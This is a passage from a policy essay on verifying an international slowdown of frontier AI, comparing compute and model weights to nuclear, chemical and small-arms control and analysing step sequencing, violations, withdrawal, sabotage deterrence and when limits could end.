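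Researchers also need a future, and former weapons scientists are a closer comparison for them than former fighters. From 1994, a centre in Moscow funded mainly by the United States, the European Union and Japan paid Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad. Many of those scientists had lost most of their income, but leading AI researchers can earn a great deal almost anywhere, so an ordinary grant would probably not persuade them to stay. Access to large amounts of compute for safety research might be more attractive, especially if the limit made compute hard to get elsewhere. Employers could also spread bonuses over several years and make them conditional on following the rules.

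Researchers would have reason to resent being treated like fighters, since they have broken no law. An agreement that registered researchers or restricted where they could work would need a much stronger justification than one that registered chips.

### Nuclear or chemical arms control for compute?

Nuclear comparisons usually liken chips to uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that both need expensive facilities, have safe and harmful uses, and come in grades that inspectors can measure. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that checking large training runs need not be harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed, given early preparation and ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets.

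The comparison works well for counting chips and tracking new ones from the factory. It is less useful at borders, because nuclear material gives off detectable radiation and chips do not. It is also little help in working out how to inspect an operating data centre. Vaynman and Volpe point out that a visit to a nuclear power plant reveals almost nothing about a country's conventional forces, whereas checks on AI models could expose military and commercial secrets.

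Unlike Vaynman and Volpe, Katzke and Futerman expect projects to build superintelligence to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That might be true of a dedicated state project, but in 2026 the companies closest to the frontier also sell their models to millions of people, so Vaynman and Volpe's description fits them better.

Chemical arms control deals with this mixture more directly. Many of the ingredients and plants that can be used to make chemical weapons also have civilian uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lets industry continue under supervision. Its inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sorts chemicals by risk and inspects commercial plants. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the system works even where harmful production looks much like legitimate production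 and is easy to conceal.

Syria shows how disarmament can fail when it relies on what a state declares. After Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, the OPCW oversaw the destruction of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Destroying the declared chemicals had not removed Syria's ability to use a chemical weapon.

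Nuclear control is therefore the better guide to supplying and counting chips, and chemical control to supervising their use. Both comparisons are weaker if a small amount of compute can be dangerous. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The LLM Mirage*, reject the belief that security risks grow in proportion to the compute used to train frontier language models. To the extent that they are right, biological weapons may be a closer match, and the treaty that bans them has no inspectors. Wan and colleagues compare military AI to biological weapons because both can rely on civilian equipment.

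### State secrets or digital piracy for weights?

In *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, Li, Zhu and Lyu propose moving the focus of disarmament from hardware to model weights and training records. They would use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about a model without revealing the model. Such a proof might show that a declared model meets a rule, but it could not rule out undeclared copies.

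*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests checking that licensed holders of a shared model don't copy it, the way inspectors check that power plants don't divert nuclear material. But copying a model, unlike stealing plutonium, leaves nothing missing from the inventory.

Closed weights are more like a state secret. Their value depends on only a few people having them, and nobody can reverse a leak. Hatz describes a study of the Manhattan Project that concluded key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, even with wartime security. Weights are harder to move than ideas, but an old model may still be dangerous after an ordinary secret would have gone out of date.

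Once weights are public, digital piracy is the better comparison. A government can close the main download sites and make copying illegal, but some people will keep their copies and share them privately. Film companies can tolerate that if most customers still pay, but a government worried about biological weapons can't be satisfied with stopping most people. But a pirated film plays on any phone, while a trillion-weight model needs chips worth several hundred thousand dollars, which gives governments a means of controlling the largest models that film companies never had.

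### Which lessons survive?

Much of the UN's weapons procedure could carry over to chips: serial numbers, tags, guarded stores and regular spot checks. Under its rule of checking a tenth of the serial numbers each week, inspectors would check 5,000 of Birch's 50,000 chips. If someone had secretly removed 50, the inspectors would have a 99.5 per cent chance of noticing at least one missing that week. The procedure would need to change for chips that stay in use, because inspectors must also check what those chips are doing. If the parties are rival states, neither should have to destroy so many chips that it could no longer respond to cheating by the other.

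Experience with armed groups' hidden weapons stores is more useful for controlling weights than experience with collecting their weapons. The parties to an agreement should expect undeclared copies to turn up and decide in advance how they will respond. A period for developers to declare forgotten copies without penalty would help separate mistakes from later concealment. Witnesses can watch a developer delete its declared copies, but nobody should use the number of deletions to measure disarmament in the way the UN used the number of rifles collected.

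The most useful lessons for managing people come from the reintegration of former fighters. Researchers and companies need worthwhile work for as long as the limit lasts, and some of the reward should come later and depend on compliance. The camps where fighters gather to disarm have no sensible equivalent for researchers, and inspectors cannot collect what a researcher knows. An agreement can make using that knowledge in a forbidden project less attractive, and controlling chips can make it harder.

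## In what order should the steps be taken?

Suppose Alder and Birch announce that they will merge in six months. Anyone who dislikes the plan then has six months to copy the weights. This might be a researcher who expects to lose a job, an executive who wants something to fall back on, or a foreign spy who expects the merged company to have better security. Copying the file takes 13 minutes on an ordinary data-centre connection. If the two companies had limited outgoing data before the announcement, most of these people would have been unable to take a copy.

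A limit on training can backfire in a similar way. Suppose Alder has 50,000 chips, and Birch has 50,000 declared chips and 10,000 hidden ones. If the limit stops both from training large models on declared chips, Birch's 20 per cent advantage in compute would become a monopoly on large training runs, because only its hidden chips could still do them. Those chips could match Alder's original run in just under a year.

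### A candidate sequence

One workable order has seven steps, each of which makes a later one safer or easier to check.

| Step | Why it comes at this point | When it could start |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure existing weights | News of an agreement gives people a reason to take copies | At once, though reaching SL3 takes six to twelve months |
| 2. Start custody records | Nobody can reconstruct a model's history afterwards | With the next training run |
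| 3. Freeze transfers | Chips and copies could otherwise move to hidden places before the count | On the day the two sides announce the agreement |
| 4. Exchange declarations | Inspectors need a list to check | Within days for large sites, months for small ones |
| 5. Gather chips | Inspectors can't watch thousands of small sites | As soon as the large sites have room |
| 6. Check what the chips do | A limit means little if nobody can detect a breach | At once with inspectors on site, in a few years with better equipment |
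| 7. Restrict training, or move custody of the weights | A cheat now has few unmonitored chips to use | After the checks have worked for some time |

Alder can take the first two steps on its own, without helping Birch. Its records can be hashes that it keeps private until an agreement requires it to share them. Security also has to come before declarations, because a list of the sites that hold Alder's best model would be useful to a thief.

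The freeze covers new sites, new buyers and new holders of the weights, so Alder could still load its model onto the chips that serve its customers. Each side could first send the other a hash of its declaration and reveal the declaration only after both hashes had arrived. Birch then couldn't read Alder's declaration and shorten its own to match.

The steps can overlap. Inspectors could check the work at a large data centre while smaller owners are still moving their chips. But delaying the training limit until the end would let both developers build more capable models in the meantime. Whether the delay is acceptable depends mainly on how fast AI is improving.

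### Ten matched steps

Gathering chips gradually limits what either side can gain by cheating. Say that Alder and Birch each have 100 units of compute, with 500 chips to a unit. They agree to place 10 units each under monitoring every month for ten months, and each may stop if the other does. If Birch breaks its promise at any step, it has only 10 more unmonitored units than Alder:

| Step at which Birch cheats | Alder's unmonitored units | Birch's unmonitored units |
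|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the developers had placed everything under monitoring on the same day, Birch could have gained 100 units by cheating. Smaller steps reduce the possible gain from cheating, which eases the fear of disarming first that Walter found in civil wars.

Ten units are 5,000 chips, which could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the month before the next step. That is 4 per cent of Alder's original training run, but five times the limit in the MIRI group's draft treaty. Ten steps would therefore give good protection if the threshold is high but poor protection if it is low.

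The result also depends on quick detection. If inspectors took 75 days to notice that Birch had stopped complying, Alder would have completed three steps and Birch would have a 30-unit advantage. Hidden chips are a worse problem, because if Birch began with 130 units and declared 100, it could comply with every step and finish with 30 units while Alder had none. The parties therefore need to search for hidden chips before the first step and keep searching throughout.

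The last steps carry the most risk, because 10 units matter more to a side that has nothing else. Alder and Birch could shrink the steps as they went. If each step covered a fifth of the compute still unmonitored, a side that cheated would never have more than 1.25 times the other's unmonitored compute. But after ten steps, each would still have about 11 unmonitored units.

Weights can't be divided this way. Suppose Alder and Birch each have ten copies of their own model and delete one a month. After nine months, each still has the whole model and can do nearly everything with it that it could before. In the tenth month, Alder deletes its last copy and Birch keeps one. Birch's advantage is then the full value of the model, the same as if both had agreed to delete every copy on the first day and only Alder had done so.

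Developers should place their best current models in custody last, once monitoring has made it hard to use a retained copy on a large scale. They could start with their oldest models, which bring in little money, and move to newer ones as trust grows. Starting custody records early would also help, because the undocumented models from before the agreement would gradually become less valuable than newer ones with complete records.

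### When one side leads

Equal steps are unfair if the parties start with different amounts of chips. If Alder has 100 units and Birch has 50, and each places 10 units under monitoring at every step, then after five steps Birch has nothing unmonitored and Alder still has 50 units. They could instead each place a tenth of their initial chips under monitoring at every step, 10 units for Alder and 5 for Birch. But Birch would then risk more than Alder, because Alder would gain 10 units by cheating and Birch only 5.

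The leader can reduce this problem by going first at each step. Alder places 10 units under monitoring, and Birch places its 5 only after the inspectors confirm that Alder has done so. Birch risks nothing within the step, and Alder risks 5 units, a loss it could bear more easily than Birch could.

A lead in the models themselves also gives Alder some time to act alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. If Alder led Birch by six and a half months and halved its rate of progress while Birch kept its pace, the lead would last thirteen months. It might last longer, because Birch's progress depends partly on learning from Alder. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work through distillation, published research and other means.

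This argument suggests that American developers could take some early steps without waiting for Beijing, but it may not persuade Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable. Nobody had a clear answer, and current policy seems to imply that a larger lead is always better. If the United States insists on a larger lead first but never says how large, the later steps may never begin.

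### When progress is fast

As training becomes more efficient, each unit of hidden compute can do more work. If efficiency triples each year, 10 units at the end of the ten months can do work that would have taken 25 at the start. If it grows sixtyfold a year, the top of the range that Barnett cites, they can do work that would have taken 300, which is more than the two developers had combined at the start. Limiting a cheat's advantage to 10 units would then offer little protection.

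If progress is faster, the steps therefore need to be quicker and the limit on training needs to come earlier, even if it is crude. Alder and Birch could agree on the first day to start no training run larger than their last one. Inspectors would initially have to concentrate on the biggest data centres, so they might miss a hidden site. But waiting for perfect checks would let both developers train ever larger models in the meantime.

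If AI could build its own successors, even the advantage gained from a single step might be too large. The order of the steps would then matter less than whether the parties had started in time.

### The timetable in the MIRI group's draft

Scher and colleagues take roughly this approach. Their draft treaty bans large training runs from the day it takes effect, before inspectors have found all the chips. The deadlines for bringing clusters under monitoring depend on their size:

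| Clusters larger than | Deadline | Time the smallest would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The smallest cluster in each group would come under monitoring just before it could break the limit, but a larger one might break it first. A cluster with 5,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two and a third days, more than a week before its deadline. Before the treaty took effect, governments would narrow this gap by starting to watch every cluster above 1,000 chips and installing cameras and devices that limit outgoing data. On the treaty's first day, staff would go to the major data centres to make sure nobody removed chips.

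Scher and colleagues acknowledge that counting chips in stages gives states more chances to hide them. But it covers most of the compute quickly, because relatively few sites hold the great majority of AI chips.

They also sketch a longer path to the treaty in six stages, which they present as hypothetical:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
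2. They open secure channels, give notice of large training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on important AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. Developers build it safely.

The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would fit into the first two stages. But they have not agreed to exchange lists of data centres or give notice of training runs.

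The six stages include no step for securing or recording weights, although Scher and colleagues call for better security in a separate list of immediate measures. The omission is understandable because their treaty would let developers keep existing models, but it is a serious gap for a plan that would also put weights under joint custody.

### Preparing without an agreement

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed a less drastic plan in response to the employees' open letter. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend 23 measures that they think would be worthwhile even if the feared risks never appeared. The government would first set thresholds by defining which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks, without yet imposing any limits. It would encourage a developer that crossed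 a threshold to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing models.

Several of the measures prepare for the early steps of the candidate sequence. Defence and intelligence agencies would help write guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government building. The Commerce Department would track where American companies sell their chips. American officials would use the dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

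Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment might make an agreement harder to reach. Fist and colleagues also want these controls, so that a longer lead gives the United States more time and bargaining power. China already objects to such controls and might refuse to declare its chips to a rival that was trying to cut off its supply. At some point, the United States would have to decide whether to keep extending its lead or give up some of it in exchange for an agreement.

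The plan's main advantage is that most of it needs nobody else's consent. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and colleagues warn that the kind of slowdown they prefer will be impossible without preparation now, though they are unsure whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

### Research that has to begin early

Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They list several projects that have to start early:

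- guard computers that watch AI chips
- data centres that both sides trust
- chips that can run models but not train them
- systems for tracking chips and their supply chain
- better protection for weights

The Institute for Progress proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a consortium with industry, which would set up test sites, offer prizes and build one data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. Two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would start their own programmes. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's help.

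Some writers think governments could begin without waiting for this research. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that unapproved training could be extremely hard to hide from inspectors who worked alongside a developer's staff, questioned them and examined the hardware by hand. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who assessed AI risks for the US government, disagree. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris says the technology to confirm that China has stopped doesn't exist today.

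Both may be right, because simple methods can work where a rival lets inspectors in but not where it keeps them out.

Research and tracking also support each other. Scher and colleagues think engineers could add new security features to existing chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. An agreement could so begin with intrusive inspections and relax them as better devices became available. Under the draft treaty, owners must switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't adequately verify, so they have a reason to help.

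Governments may not get to choose when the steps begin. The Harrises consider a formal treaty unrealistic, partly because the US Senate would have to ratify it. They expect Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI disaster that kills many people. The leaders might then want results within weeks, and could use only methods that were already built and tested.

### What happens after a violation?

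Most alarms will probably have innocent causes, such as a clerical error or a broken camera, so the first step should be to ask for an explanation. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation isn't good enough, the treaty's Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the government has to let inspectors into the site within 24 hours.

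If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But its decisions require consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China. If Birch were Chinese, China could block an inspection of Birch or a finding against it. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the information the inspectors collect, so each can reach its own conclusion.

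A proportionate response to a violation would fit the ten-step plan. If Birch withheld 10 units, Alder could take 10 units back out of monitoring and suspend the next step. This would restore the balance without ending the agreement, and Alder could reverse it when Birch complied. A proportionate response would not work for weights. If inspectors found that Birch had kept a copy of a surrendered model, Alder might restore equality by taking back its copy, but both sides would then be using the dangerous model. Tighter control of Birch's chips would be a better response.

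Powering down a site is a stronger measure, but still reversible. Inspectors can easily confirm that 50,000 chips are off, because a data centre that normally draws 50 megawatts will draw very little. Customers would lose service, however, so the operator might first switch off only the chips in question.

For two companies in one country, the government could give the order. Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both American parties introduced in July 2026, includes an emergency shutdown power. He points out that one Commerce Department official would be in charge of enforcement. If that official didn't want to act, nobody else could, because the bill would also override state laws.

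Between rival states, the owner would have to cooperate. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. The switches would make a response fast and certain. But each side would be tempted to use them in an unrelated crisis, and a hacker who gained control of them could disable both countries' AI at once.

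### Leaving the agreement

A state could also withdraw openly. The draft requires twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before leaving, the state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

Twelve months is a long warning only if the state keeps to these terms. In that time, Birch's 50,000 chips could repeat Alder's original training run five times. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to surrender the means to do it. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

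Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would greatly lengthen the warning time, because rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against it, since society would lose the benefits of existing AI. As a compromise, their draft lets the council limit how many new chips the world makes each year, so that nobody can build up a large reserve before withdrawing.

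### Deterrence by sabotage

When every other response fails, the draft permits "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to seizing chips and bombing data centres. A state could act on credible evidence without the council's prior approval, but it would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed. The council would review the action afterwards.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that threats of this kind can create stability without a treaty. In their view, any state would feel threatened if a rival came close to superintelligence, whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. The state would therefore sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling its training runs or, in an extreme case, by attacking its data centres. Because each side expects this, neither dares to bid openly for dominance. They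 call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the leading AI powers' position.

To keep the threat from causing an accidental war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside the centres.

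Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts the threat is believable. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state might also think it could finish its superintelligence before it was attacked. He fears both sides would watch each other with growing suspicion and might strike by mistake.

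He adds that nuclear deterrence worked because each superpower knew it couldn't escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on striking before the rival is ready.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small advances, so there may never be a moment when a state must attack or accept defeat. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering, continue their own research and make society more resilient. His plan offers less protection if he is wrong about the pace, and he concedes that leaders who saw a sudden, decisive advantage coming might be tempted to act.

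A treaty would answer some of his objections to MAIM. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would provide the threshold that MAIM lacks, and inspectors would learn more than spies do. Gathering the chips would also leave fewer targets, making the threat to attack them more believable. But it would make a surprise attack more attractive too, and a state that feared one would rather scatter and hide its AI infrastructure, as Mazarr advises, which would defeat the purpose of gathering the chips.

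Before they exchange lists of declared sites, the parties could therefore promise not to attack those sites. India and Pakistan made a similar promise about their nuclear facilities in a 1988 agreement, and they swap lists of those facilities every January, even in years when relations are very bad. The promise would need an exception for a site that was openly breaking the limit, and a state looking for an excuse to attack could abuse it. Sabotage looks most defensible as a last resort within an agreement, and states probably can't rely on it to replace one.

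### When could the limits end?

Scher and colleagues would keep their limits for as long as advanced AI remained catastrophically dangerous, which they think could be decades. They suggest several possible conditions for lifting them:

- Researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in making AI follow human intentions.
- Experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence.
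- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- One internationally monitored project carries out further development.

Governments might also require plans for dealing with mass unemployment or concentrated power.

These conditions are hard to measure. Researchers can test a method on today's models, but they can't safely build a superintelligent system to find out whether the method still works. Since the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could also keep the limits in place for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. The parties would review the agreement every three years, but a reluctant member could still refuse to lift the limits.

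Strict conditions for relaxing the rules protect against commercial pressure to relax them too soon. But if governments think the conditions are impossible to meet, they will have more reason to cheat or withdraw. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might eventually have to choose between letting a secret project continue and ending the agreement to compete with it.

Fist and colleagues' approach would make it easier to resume development. Limits would apply only to research that crossed a threshold, and developers could continue once safety work or better defences had reduced the risk. But someone would still have to judge when the risk was low enough, while the companies waiting to continue would have a lot of money at stake.

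Governments could relax the limits gradually, for example by raising the training threshold from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and testing the resulting models for a year. They could lower the threshold again if the tests went badly, but they couldn't recall a model whose weights had spread. They should therefore lift controls on copying last. New models could at first stay on monitored machines under joint custody, and their developers could publish or transfer the weights only after the tests had gone well.
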